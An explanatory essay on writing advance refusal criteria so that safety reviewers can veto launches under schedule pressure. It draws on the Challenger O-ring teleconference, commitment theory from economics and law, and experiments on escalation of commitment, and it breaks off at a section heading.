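# Writing refusal criteria that let safety reviewers block launches under schedule pressure

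## What a launch veto is and how a deadline defeats it

A launch veto is a refusal by an appointed reviewer that stops a risky undertaking from going ahead. Space agencies, drug regulators, software companies and AI laboratories all give somebody the job of judging whether the next flight, trial or release is safe enough, and objecting if it isn't. Objecting is harder when the date is near and people have arranged their work around it. One remedy is to write the grounds for refusal in advance, so that the reviewer can point to a condition that everyone accepted before the pressure began. It is unsettled whether this makes a refusal harder to reverse than case-by-case judgement does. The question arises sharply in a telephone conference that NASA and its contractor held on 27 January 1986, the evening before the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger.

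### The teleconference

The shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber rings, the primary and secondary O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, explained how they worked in hearings published in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). When the motor lights, gas pressure pushes the primary ring across its groove and squeezes it into the gap between the metal parts, where it seals. For roughly the first 170 milliseconds the gap barely changes, and the secondary ring can seal the joint if the primary ring fails. Then the rising pressure bends the joint and widens the gap, and the secondary ring may lose contact with the metal. The primary ring therefore has to seal quickly,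 and cold slows it down. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, compared using a chilled ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

Engineers had found soot behind primary rings after earlier flights, a sign of "blow-by", hot gas getting past the seal. The worst case was flight 51-C in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F. On 27 January 1986 crosswinds forced NASA to scrub the launch, and managers aimed for 9:38 the next morning, when the forecast was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers met in Utah, faxed their charts to NASA and joined the call at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, presented the written recommendation not to fly until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest of any previous flight. According to the Rogers Commission, Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told NASA that he could not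 recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he had challenged Thiokol's logic. By his account, no launch commit criterion (one of the shuttle's written go/no-go limits) existed for joint temperature, the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing criteria, and Thiokol was proposing to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch". He said that with a 53°F limit, NASA might not be able to launch until April. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, told the commission he remembered Mulloy calling such criteria a predetermined set of constraints and saying "you don't do that the night before a launch".

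The managers had some reason to distrust the 53°F limit, because it was only the lowest temperature in flight experience and no test had shown that the seal failed below it. Another flight had suffered blow-by at 75°F, which made the link with cold less clear, although Boisjoly answered that the soot from the colder flight was blacker and covered a wider arc. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, later complained to reporters that Thiokol had been ready to launch at about 40°F that morning but asked for 53°F twelve hours later. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* reported a Thiokol official's reply that 40°F was within the booster's operating specifications and the mid-20s did not look the same.

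Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again and gave up when nobody responded. Mason then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four executives made the decision. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. A booster joint failed, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

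### Which limits were in writing

Mulloy was right that no one had ever written a temperature limit for the joint. Several other temperature limits did apply that night, and testimony to the Rogers Commission shows what they were.

| Quantity | Written limit | Position that night |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature at the pad | Launch commit criterion of 31°F | Forecast of 26°F for the planned hour |
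| Air temperature the motor must tolerate, by specification | 31°F | Coldest test of O-ring and putty together known to Mulloy: 40°F |
| Average temperature of the propellant | 40°F to 90°F | About 55°F, within the limit |
| Batteries and fuel modules in the booster | Minimum temperatures in the launch commit criteria | NASA predicted no violation |
| Surface of the booster | None | Ice crew measured about 8°F low on the right booster and did not report it |
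| Joint or O-ring | None | Thiokol asked for 53°F |

The forecast for 9:38 was therefore below the one written limit on air temperature, but nobody on the call seems to have used it. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that he learned of the 31°F figure only afterwards. He argued instead from the range of 40°F to 90°F, which he thought applied to every part of the motor. Mulloy replied that it applied only to the average temperature of the propellant. McDonald thought this reading absurd, because that much propellant insulates itself and would cool by only a few degrees after hours of extreme cold. He was probably right about the physics, but the text supported Mulloy, and the objectors could not rely on a limit that measured the wrong quantity.

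Because of a written criterion, managers took a problem with booster recovery further up the hierarchy than the engineers' objection to a seal on which seven lives depended. About half an hour after the reversal, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager one level above them, because the seas where ships were to recover the spent boosters exceeded a launch commit criterion. The criterion was only advisory, but it obliged them to discuss the condition. Aldrich heard that NASA would probably lose parachutes and other hardware worth about a million dollars, and he decided to go ahead. Nobody told him about the O-rings. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the seal dispute had violated no launch commit criterion and needed no waiver, so it belonged at his own level.

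The joints did have other written safeguards, but these had failed. A 1980 Marshall memorandum made every open problem in the most critical categories a "launch constraint" until engineers had resolved it or could show why it would not recur on the next flight. In July 1985, after gas had eaten through to a secondary O-ring in a nozzle joint, Mulloy imposed such a constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row. The tracking report for the joints between segments, where Challenger would fail, listed no constraint. Before Challenger's flight a clerk mistakenly closed the entries for both types of joint, but Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he had regarded the constraint as still in force and had in effect waived it again. He took a constraint to mean that the flight readiness review had to examine the latest damage and confirm that the reasons for flying were still valid.

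The joint's official classification did not stop the launch either. Since December 1982 NASA had listed the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that it had no back-up and its failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Yet the case for launching relied on the secondary ring as a back-up. Mulloy and Hardy argued that the listing described the joint only after it had bent, so the second ring still counted as a back-up in the first instants of ignition. At the Rogers Commission's hearings, commission member Arthur Walker compared this to a baseball manager planning to use a relief pitcher he had put on the disabled list. Sally Ride, another member, objected that top NASA officials had signed the classification, and that engineers should not be able to treat the joint as safer the day before a launch.

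### Two readings of the decision

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed process. It found that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards, that no system made all levels of management consider waivers, and that Thiokol's executives reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. On this reading, the solution is a limit in a document that every level of management consults, with waivers that top managers cannot miss. The best support for this idea comes from Gene Thomas, the launch director, who told the commission that if he had known of a 53°F limit, "we wouldn't have launched if it hadn't been 53 degrees". But he said this a month after the accident, when it would have been hard to give any other answer.

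The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a different view in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident. According to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, she set out to study misconduct and picked the three most controversial apparent breaches of the rules. She found that in each the managers had acted "completely in accordance with NASA rules". She thought members of the commission had mistaken NASA's formal waiver procedure for careless disregard of requirements. Her explanation was the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers find unexpected damage, analyse it, conclude that the design can tolerate it, and fly again without disaster. They then come to expect that damage, and only worse damage alarms them. Vaughan also cited a schedule and budget that made compromise routine, and the loss of detail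 as reports moved up the hierarchy.

The numbers for the nozzle joint fit her account well. Analysts had predicted that the primary ring could erode by 90 thousandths of an inch at worst. On the flight that led to the 1985 constraint, erosion reached 171 thousandths. Mulloy's team concluded that the ring had never sealed and extended the model to cover that case. The new model predicted at most 75 thousandths of erosion on the secondary ring, and the team compared this with tests in which a ring eroded by 125 thousandths still sealed. NASA also doubled the pressure of the leak check so that a bad primary ring would show up before flight. Each step had a reason. When Robert Hotz of the Rogers Commission suggested that the criteria for safe flight had risen along with the damage, Mulloy said this was correct.

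Vaughan's reading is more troubling for anyone drafting refusal criteria. If the managers followed their procedures and still gradually accepted more risk, another limit under the same procedures could loosen too. The limit would need a basis other than recent experience, such as the original design's assumption that no O-ring would erode at all, and probably someone outside the team that wants to fly to control it. But her account explains 1985 better than it explains the final evening. Thiokol's engineers had lived with the erosion for years and still refused for the first time, so something other than gradual habituation must have undone that refusal.

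### The terms

The case also illustrates the basic terms. The *launch* is the step that exposes people outside the project to the risk, here a flight whose crew had no part in the booster project. The *reviewer* is the person or body that judges whether the launch is safe enough. Thiokol was the reviewer for the motor because NASA required contractors to certify their hardware in writing, although its contract gave it a conflict of interest. The Rogers Commission noted with surprise that no one had thought to invite NASA's own safety staff to the call. The *decision owner* has the formal power to order the launch. Here that was Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, who never heard of the objection.

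A *veto* is a refusal that stops the launch unless someone reverses it. An objection that the decision owner may simply ignore is *advice*. Thiokol's first recommendation worked as a veto because Hardy would not launch over it and Mulloy would not proceed without Hardy. McDonald kept protesting at Kennedy after the reversal, and that was advice: the NASA managers told him they would pass his concerns on in an advisory capacity. (NASA has since written rules for dissenters in his position.)

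A *refusal criterion* is a written condition, fixed before the launch is reviewed, under which the reviewer must or may refuse. Its *trigger* is the observable fact or test result that brings it into force, such as a thermometer reading below 31°F at the pad. Thiokol's engineers worked out their 53°F figure that afternoon, so it was a judgement about that launch rather than a criterion. A *waiver* is a recorded permission to launch even though a criterion is met. An *override* is a decision by the decision owner, or by someone above the reviewer, to launch against a refusal, with or without a waiver procedure. Thiokol's executives overrode their engineers, but NASA never had to override Thiokol, because Thiokol withdrew its refusal. A refusal's *durability*, the likelihood that it stands until its grounds have been removed, therefore matters more than the formal power to refuse. Lund's recommendation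 reached Kennedy at about 9:30 p.m. and was withdrawn by about 11, although the cold was still expected.

### How the date worked on the refusal

The approaching launch weakened the refusal by moving the burden of proof onto the reviewer, shortening the review, setting a guaranteed loss against a harm that was only probable, and isolating the people who objected.

Normally a contractor had to prove that its hardware was ready. McDonald described reviews in which he had to justify even trivial defects in great detail. Several Thiokol witnesses said that the burden of proof was reversed that night. Boisjoly quoted a colleague's summary that it was up to them "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund said much the same when he explained his change of mind to the Rogers Commission: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Mulloy and Hardy denied any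 such reversal, and Mulloy testified that he would have questioned a recommendation to launch just as hard. The events of that evening count against his claim. NASA spent about two hours on the refusal and, according to Boisjoly's account in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, accepted the change to a launch recommendation without any probing discussion. The engineers' main worry was that they had no data for such cold, and once they had to prove the launch unsafe, that lack of data counted in favour of flying. Whoever drafts a refusal criterion can decide beforehand which side has the burden of proof.

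Time was short at every stage. The engineers in Utah met at about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, and eight and a half hours later their recommendation had been overturned. The call began before the charts with their conclusions had arrived. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get better data on how cold rings recover their shape, and he could not produce it in an evening. McDonald proposed waiting for the afternoon, when he expected 48°F to 50°F, but the managers said they had already rejected that because of conditions at an overseas emergency landing site. William Rogers, who chaired the commission, wondered why anyone would ask for a recess of five minutes instead of five hours on a matter of such importance.

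The effect of a delay on the schedule was easy to state. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, expected suitable morning temperatures by Thursday, two days after the planned launch. A standing 53°F limit would have had a much larger effect. McDonald's notes, which the Rogers Commission reproduced, have Mulloy objecting that NASA would never reach 24 launches a year under such a limit. Boisjoly, by contrast, could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to him that he could not have proved the joints would fail, since most of them held. The influence of money is less clear. The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* reports that Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty for a delay due to the boosters, with an $800 million contract up for renewal. Mulloy testified that the penalty applied to a catastrophic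 failure, which would have pushed the company towards caution, and that schedule played no part in his decision.

The engineers' isolation also kept their objections from stopping the launch. At Thiokol, the engineers had no vote in the final decision. Boisjoly left the room "feeling badly defeated" and later could not remember Reinartz asking for other views. The line was muted during the caucus, so NASA's managers heard none of the argument in Utah, and they took the silence that followed for agreement. Ben Powers, an engineer at Marshall, also had doubts, but he voiced them to his own superiors and they went no further. William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the Rogers Commission that he would have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

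### Would an earlier limit have held?

If NASA had written a 53°F minimum into the launch commit criteria in the summer of 1985, Mulloy would have lost his main procedural complaint, because the limit would have been one of the predetermined constraints he said he respected. Launching below it would have required a waiver, and Aldrich would probably have heard about the dispute, as he did about the recovery ships. But Aldrich accepted the loss of the parachutes in a short telephone call, and Mulloy had lifted the O-ring constraint six times without the people above him noticing.

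It is also doubtful that anyone would have set a 53°F limit in 1985. After the cold flight that January, Thiokol told NASA that the next flight could safely have the same blow-by, and Mulloy recalled no great concern about temperature in the months that followed. When Ride suggested to him that nobody had the data to know whether the joint needed a temperature limit, or what it should be, he told the Rogers Commission, "That is a correct statement." A limit set months earlier therefore raises two questions: whether people with time to spare but little data would have written it, and whether the same people would have obeyed it with a shuttle on the pad.

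## Written rules or judgement: the theory and the experiments

In the 1970s, economists studying inflation asked why a government that announces a sensible policy often has good reason to drop it when the time comes to carry it out. Launch decisions raise a similar problem, and the economists' answer is the main theoretical argument for writing refusal criteria in advance. Lawyers and organisational theorists have since worked out the drawbacks of such rules, and psychologists have tested whether people who set a stopping point beforehand actually stop there.

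### The case for binding in advance

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once people have built them, its best course is to pay for dams and levees. Builders can predict this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. If the government could credibly rule out flood protection from the start, sensible people would live elsewhere, and it would never have to leave anyone unprotected.

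A reviewer who judges each launch on its merits at the last moment is in much the same position as that government. By then the project has spent its money, promised customers a date and perhaps skipped some tests, so approval may be the best choice left. Project managers can foresee this, which gives them less reason to pay for the tests. If they knew that the reviewer would refuse a launch without test data, many of them would run the tests, so on this argument a refusal criterion has most of its effect months before the review.

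The general version is a model with two periods. The policymaker chooses policies π1 and π2, people respond with actions x1 and x2, and S measures how well society does. People choose x1 partly on the basis of the π2 they expect. A policymaker who waits until the second period treats x1 as a fact and picks the π2 that satisfies

(∂S/∂x2)(∂X2/∂π2) + ∂S/∂π2 = 0,

where X1 and X2 are the functions that describe people's responses. The best plan drawn up at the outset satisfies a longer condition:

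(∂S/∂x2)(∂X2/∂π2) + ∂S/∂π2 + (∂X1/∂π2)[∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂X2/∂x1)] = 0.

The extra term is the degree to which people's early behaviour depends on the policy they expect later, multiplied by how much that behaviour matters. For a launch, π2 is the reviewer's decision and x1 is the testing that the project does beforehand. If the project would test just as thoroughly whatever decision it expected, the extra term is zero and case-by-case judgement does no worse than a written rule. So the argument for written rules is strongest when reviewers depend on evidence that only the project can produce and would rather not produce.

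Kydland and Prescott said that discretion fails even when policymakers are clever, well-meaning and far-sighted. That makes their result more general, but it also means they were not writing about pressure. On the evening before Challenger's last flight, part of the trouble was that people's view of the risk shifted as the launch approached. A written limit might also help with that, because people set it when they had less reason for wishful thinking. This is a claim about psychology, and the economic model does not support it.

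In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a person under pressure can gain by giving up some of his freedom. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off instead of $3,000 better off, so he will refuse. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to lower the price to that amount.

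A written criterion can help a reviewer in the same way, since "I am not allowed to approve this" leaves less to argue about than "I would rather not". But the other side has to know about the commitment and believe it. Schelling also pointed out that an opponent can look for a reading of the commitment under which it does not apply, which lets the committed party back down without embarrassment. Mulloy's reading of the booster's temperature range as a limit on the propellant alone had that effect. If both sides commit to incompatible positions, neither can give way. This could happen to a contractor who faces heavy penalties for delay and a reviewer who may not waive a limit.

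Kydland and Prescott gave practical advice that fits Schelling's point about ambiguity. They recommended rules simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years. An organisation could likewise delay any change to its refusal criteria until the launch after next, so that the project that wants the change would not benefit from it.

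### The case for judgement

Binding criteria have drawbacks, which legal theory explains most clearly. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared laws whose content is set before people act with laws whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, whereas a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because a court has to decide later what counted as excessive. Rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to work out the right limit in advance. Standards take more work to use, both for the person deciding how to behave and for the judge. A refusal criterion is a rule, while a reviewer who asks only whether a launch is "safe enough" is applying a standard.

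Suppose, for illustration, that writing a set of criteria takes 60 days of expert time and shortens each review from seven days to two. The criteria then save five days per launch, so after twelve launches they have saved as much time as they took to write. An airline or a software company reaches twelve launches quickly. A team that will launch only one spacecraft would spend 60 days to save five, and much of that time may go to conditions that never arise.

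Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas a standard gives them little guidance until after they have acted. This is close to the flood plain argument. Engineers can design a joint to work at 31°F if a written rule specifies that temperature, but they can't design it to satisfy an opinion that a reviewer will form two years later.

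Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. He thought the usual complaint about rules, that they crudely forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones, confused the two. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters are willing to make it, and a judge applying a standard may consider only one or two facts. Thiokol's 53°F figure shows that judgement can be crude too, because it did not allow for the condition of each joint or how long the cold had lasted.

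More detail does not help with failures that nobody imagined, however. Drafters list the failures they have seen or can imagine, but a new kind of vehicle or drug can fail in some other way. The list can then do harm if people treat it as complete. The legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* holds that mentioning some things implies excluding the rest. Managers make the same inference when they say that a launch must be ready because it violates no criterion. Mulloy argued along these lines about the O-rings. A reviewer who could once refuse for any good reason may find that she can now object only on the listed criteria, which were meant to be a minimum.

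The reviewer should probably be able to refuse on unlisted grounds too, but such a refusal is still a discretionary judgement, with all the weaknesses it had before. A list may even weaken it further, because a manager can ask why nobody thought the problem important enough to write down.

### Formal and real authority

A reviewer without written criteria still has some influence, because superiors in most organisations accept most of what specialists tell them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained this by distinguishing *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate, but if she knows less than he does, she may choose something worse, so she usually approves what he proposes.

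In their model, the superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate learns them with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the option she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he makes a recommendation and she accepts it. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If a reviewer understands the risk 90% of the time and the decision owner understands it only 20% of the time, the reviewer has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If the decision owner studies the question enough to raise E to 80%, the figure falls to 18%.

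The superior investigates until the cost of learning a little more equals (1 − αe)B, where B is her profit from her preferred option and α is the share of it that she can expect when the subordinate gets his way. She therefore investigates most when a lot is at stake and when her interests differ most from his. This means a reviewer whose refusals are discretionary can have a great deal of real authority over routine launches that superiors don't care about, and lose it on an important one. A long record of superiors accepting the reviewer's advice is weak evidence that they will accept it on an important launch.

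Aghion and Tirole assume that a superior who investigates learns the truth, so when she overrules somebody she is acting on good information about her own interests. That assumption is too favourable to superiors for this purpose. The night before a launch, a decision owner may feel as confident as an informed superior because she has learned a lot about the consequences of waiting, even though she has learned very little about the seal.

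The prospect of being overruled also affects how hard reviewers work. The subordinate's reward for extra effort is (1 − E)b, where b is what he gains by getting his way. When E rises from 20% to 80%, that reward falls to a quarter of what it was, and he investigates less. A refusal that is likely to stand therefore improves reviews by giving reviewers a reason to investigate.

A reviewer with a formal veto has different problems. She can say no, but the project makes the proposal and knows more than she does. Aghion and Tirole modelled a case in which the checker can start only after receiving the proposal, and delay costs money. The shorter the project's useful life, the more cursory the check, and a checker who trusts the proposer enough approves without checking. They added that someone with a proposal the checker wouldn't like may gain by submitting it late. A checker who expects this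 should treat lateness as a warning and look more closely, though that is harder with a vehicle on the pad than in a model.

The veto may also leave the reviewer less informed. In the model, a subordinate shares what he knows only if he expects to gain more from a well-informed superior than he loses in control. He talks freely when their interests are close, but when their interests are far apart, he says more if nobody can overrule him. Engineers may therefore keep their doubts from a reviewer who can stop their project. Written criteria that require particular test results could reduce this problem, because the engineers would have less choice about what to hand over.

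Aghion and Tirole mention another way for a superior to commit to not overruling subordinates, which is to build a reputation for doing so only when it matters. This works for a patient superior who deals with many subordinates over time, but not for a single decision, where she has no future dealings to protect. This complicates the arithmetic about twelve launches. Criteria take the least effort per launch when launches are frequent, but that is also when a decision owner's reputation can partly replace them. For a one-off launch, criteria take a lot of effort and have no substitute.

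### A rule with a price for breaking it

An *escape clause* is a rule that someone in authority may break by accepting a fixed penalty, which puts it between a rule that nobody can break and advice that anybody can ignore. Susanne Lohmann, a political economist, modelled one for central banks in 1992. Governments are tempted to let inflation rise, so it helps to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. But such a banker does too little when a severe shock hits the economy. In Lohmann's model, the government can therefore override the banker if it accepts a penalty. After ordinary shocks, an override isn't worth the penalty, and the banker does as he thinks best. After an extreme shock, it would be, so the banker moves policy towards what the government wants to avoid being overridden.

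Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement inside organisations and call it *contingent delegation*. An agent may go ahead without permission, and reversing him is difficult, so the principal does it only when their plans differ greatly. Their examples include impeaching a president and removing a company's managers through a takeover.

Suppose, for example, that a reviewer has refused a launch that would bring a benefit B of 10. An accident would mean a loss of 100 and has a true probability of 0.15, so the expected harm is 15 and launching would be a mistake (10 − 15 = −5). But under pressure, the decision owner puts the probability at 0.05, so she expects a harm of 5 and a gain of 10 − 5 = 5. She overrides the refusal if that gain exceeds the override cost C.

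If overriding is free, she launches, which is a mistake. If C is 6, the refusal stands because her perceived gain is only 5. Now suppose the launch is an emergency, such as a rescue flight, with a benefit of 30. She perceives a gain of 25, which is more than C, so she overrides the refusal and launches. She is right to do so, because the true gain is 30 − 15 = 15. Setting C at 6 therefore stops the bad launch and allows the good one.

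| Override cost C | Routine launch, B = 10 (perceived gain 5, true gain −5) | More valuable launch, B = 12 (perceived gain 7, true gain −3) | Emergency, B = 30 (perceived gain 25, true gain 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Launches, wrongly | Launches, wrongly | Launches, rightly |
| 6 | Refusal stands, rightly | Launches, wrongly | Launches, rightly |
| 10 | Refusal stands, rightly | Refusal stands, rightly | Launches, rightly |
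| 30 | Refusal stands, rightly | Refusal stands, rightly | Refusal stands, wrongly |

A cost of 3 is too low to stop even the routine launch, and a cost of 30 is so high that it blocks the rescue. Any cost from 5 up to just under 25 gives the right answer in both cases, but with C at 6 the decision owner wrongly overrides in the column for B = 12. She overrides whenever the benefit is above 11, when she should do so only above 15. To close this gap, the cost must equal the amount by which she underestimates the expected harm, which is (0.15 − 0.05) × 100 = 10.

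Nobody knows that amount in advance, and pressure can increase it. With C at 6 and a benefit of 10, the decision owner will override the refusal once her estimate of the probability drops below 0.04, which requires her to be only slightly more optimistic than before. The benefit can also rise. Like the builders on the flood plain, managers who expect an override will sell the launch slot and book the ships as though the refusal did not exist, which makes cancelling more expensive. Once the avoidable costs of a delay have raised B from 10 to 12, the decision owner will override the refusal.

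A large C has drawbacks beyond the blocked rescue. The example assumes that the criterion was right to trigger a refusal. If the true probability of an accident were 0.02 and the decision owner knew it, the launch would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, but a C of 10 would still stop it. A large C therefore protects bad criteria as well as good ones, and decision owners can see this when they are asked to sign up. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argued in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that the cost of going back on a strong commitment is a key reason policymakers avoid making one. An organisation that insists on a very high C may end up with criteria so mild that they never apply.

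The effect of C, the burden of an override, also depends on what it consists of. If it is a real loss, such as a month's delay, it reduces the value of the launches that should go ahead. With C at 20, the decision owner still launches the rescue because she sees a gain of 25, but the true gain of 15 is less than the loss, and everyone would have been better off if she had not launched. A burden that falls mainly on the decision owner, such as having to defend the override in front of a board, can deter her as much while wasting much less. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point about takeovers, where part of the cost of removing managers is money that only changes hands.

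In a later article Lohmann asked where such costs come from. She thought the cost of overriding a monetary institution depended on audiences, meaning people who would notice the breach and punish it. Her view fell between those of scholars who had assumed that overriding was politically impossible and those who had assumed it cost nothing. Some breaches damage an institution's credibility, while others draw no protest. On this view, C depends on more than the wording of a criterion. Mulloy's six O-ring waivers had a written procedure behind them and still came at almost no cost to him. Kydland and Prescott's preference for simple rules also makes more sense, because an audience can punish only a breach it recognises.

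Lohmann's central bank model also gives a reason not to judge a veto by counting overrides. The banker gives way before the government has to act, so the government never overrides him. Similarly, a space agency whose managers have never overridden a safety reviewer may have strong reviewers, or it may have reviewers who withdraw whenever they expect to lose. In the model, withdrawing is useful because it happens only when the emergency is real. But if the decision owner has misjudged the risk, the reviewer gives up a correct refusal and the records show agreement, as they did after Thiokol's withdrawal.

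### Do people stop where they said they would?

The theory assumes that a rule written in advance changes what people do. Psychologists have tested this in studies of *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to keep putting money into a plan after learning that it is failing. In the usual two-stage experiment, participants choose a plan or launch a product, then decide whether to continue after the researchers tell them it is doing badly.

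Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments with senior executives, who showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing products. The researchers then tried five remedies. Two improved the information the executives had, one by drawing attention to uncertainty and possible bad outcomes, the other by drawing attention to other uses for the money. In two more, executives committed at launch to a stopping rule, either one they were given or one they wrote themselves. The fifth gave someone new the decision to stop or continue.

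The ready-made rule and the new decision maker worked best. Better information and the rules that executives wrote for themselves did little. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix), which reviews this research, says better information failed because managers distort it to justify what they have already chosen. The most useful result for launches is the contrast between the two kinds of rule. It suggests that criteria will constrain a project's managers better if somebody else chose the numbers, and that writing the criteria down beforehand is not enough.

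An earlier comparison by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) found more support for limits that people set for themselves. According to Pala and colleagues, it tested six techniques and measured how much money participants gave to a plan after negative feedback. Participants later spent less if they had to name minimum targets and accept that missing them would lead to a change of policy. Asking them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not reduce their spending.

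It is unclear why self-chosen limits worked in one study but not the other. Simonson and Staw measured amounts of money, while Boulding and colleagues asked for a decision to stop or continue. A limit might make people more cautious without making them quit. The executives may also have been better at finding reasons to ignore a limit. The safest conclusion is that self-imposed limits have some effect, but nobody should rely on them alone.

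In Simonson and Staw's work on accountability, participants who expected to be judged on how well they made their decisions put less money into the failing plan, while those who expected to be judged on how their original choice turned out put in more. Lowering the personal stakes also helped. For launches, this suggests that rewarding a decision owner for the success of the programme she started makes her harder to stop.

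In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether people change their criteria to suit a choice they already favour. In one experiment, participants assessed applicants for police chief, some with street experience and others with formal education. Participants tended to decide that the job called for whatever qualifications a male applicant had, rather than claim that the men were better qualified. When participants had to commit to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the preference for men disappeared.

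This is closer to what Mulloy's team did with the erosion model than the investment studies are. The participants who changed their criteria probably felt that they were applying fair standards, so sincerity would not have corrected them. But the evidence for the remedy comes from a single experiment in which nobody had a deadline or a budget. The remedy also depended on hiding the fact that caused the bias. A launch team can't hide the launch date from itself, but it can set its criteria before it knows which test results it will have to excuse.

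### When a limit becomes a target

A later experiment points the other way. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students at an American university a case about a company that makes emission valves for cars, adapted from the one Boulding and colleagues used. Half played a manager who had approved a new valve and managed it for two years. The others played a manager who took over after someone else had approved and managed it. Within each group, some students learned that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%, and the rest were given no minimum. All then read that the share was 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two.

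The stopping rule made students more likely to continue with the product, even though it had missed its minimum. On a nine-point scale of how bad the results looked, students with the rule gave an average of 4.17 and students without it 5.03. Liang's explanation is that the minimum becomes a new goal, easier to reach than the original one, and that people try harder as they get close to a goal. A result of 23.75% looks like a near miss when compared with the 25% minimum, even if it looks like a failure when compared with the company's original goal.

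The rule also affected students who had taken over from someone else. Those with the rule rated the results as less bad than those without it (4.64 against 5.44) and the goal as more attainable (5.57 against 4.53). Without the rule, these newcomers were more willing than the original managers to stop, as Boulding and colleagues would have predicted. Adding the rule removed much of the benefit of bringing in a new decision maker.

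The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The executives committed themselves to a rule about when to stop. Liang's students heard that the share "must be at least 25%", which a manager could easily read as a performance target with no consequence for missing it. If that explains the difference, a number needs a stated consequence before it can work as a refusal criterion. Liang also tested only a narrow miss, and the students might well have answered differently if the share had been 10%. But launch disputes tend to be over narrow misses. Few people would have argued about launching Challenger at −20°F, but the forecast was only five degrees below the written limit.

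The experiment also gives some support to the worry that people will ask for no more than the criteria require. Once students had a minimum, they compared the product with it and paid less attention to whether the product was any good.

Pala and colleagues objected to stopping rules for a different reason. They thought the rules discourage people from working out why a plan is failing, so they tested a diagnostic aid instead. Undergraduates played board members of a supermarket chain who had backed a discount strategy and could invest up to a million euros in it. After bad results, those without an aid invested about €624,000 on average. Those given a list of the factors that affect the business invested about €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors influence one another invested about €433,000. Only the diagram's effect was clearly distinguishable from chance, and the diagram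 did not do significantly better than the list.

So good analysis can help, despite the disappointing results with executives. But students who had just studied a map of the problem still put more than two fifths of the maximum into a failing strategy. A launch either happens or does not, so a small drop in enthusiasm may not change the decision.

It is also unclear how general the underlying bias is. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, in *Escalation Bias*, found little sign of it in decisions about advertising and product design, across seven comparisons with 365 participants. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested two common recommendations in a working organisation. They found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first one, and none for reducing the risk attached to failure. Bringing in a new person therefore has the broadest support of any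 remedy here, with laboratory evidence from executives and some evidence from a real workplace. There is less evidence for preset rules, and it depends more on who writes them and how.

### The superior missing from the experiments

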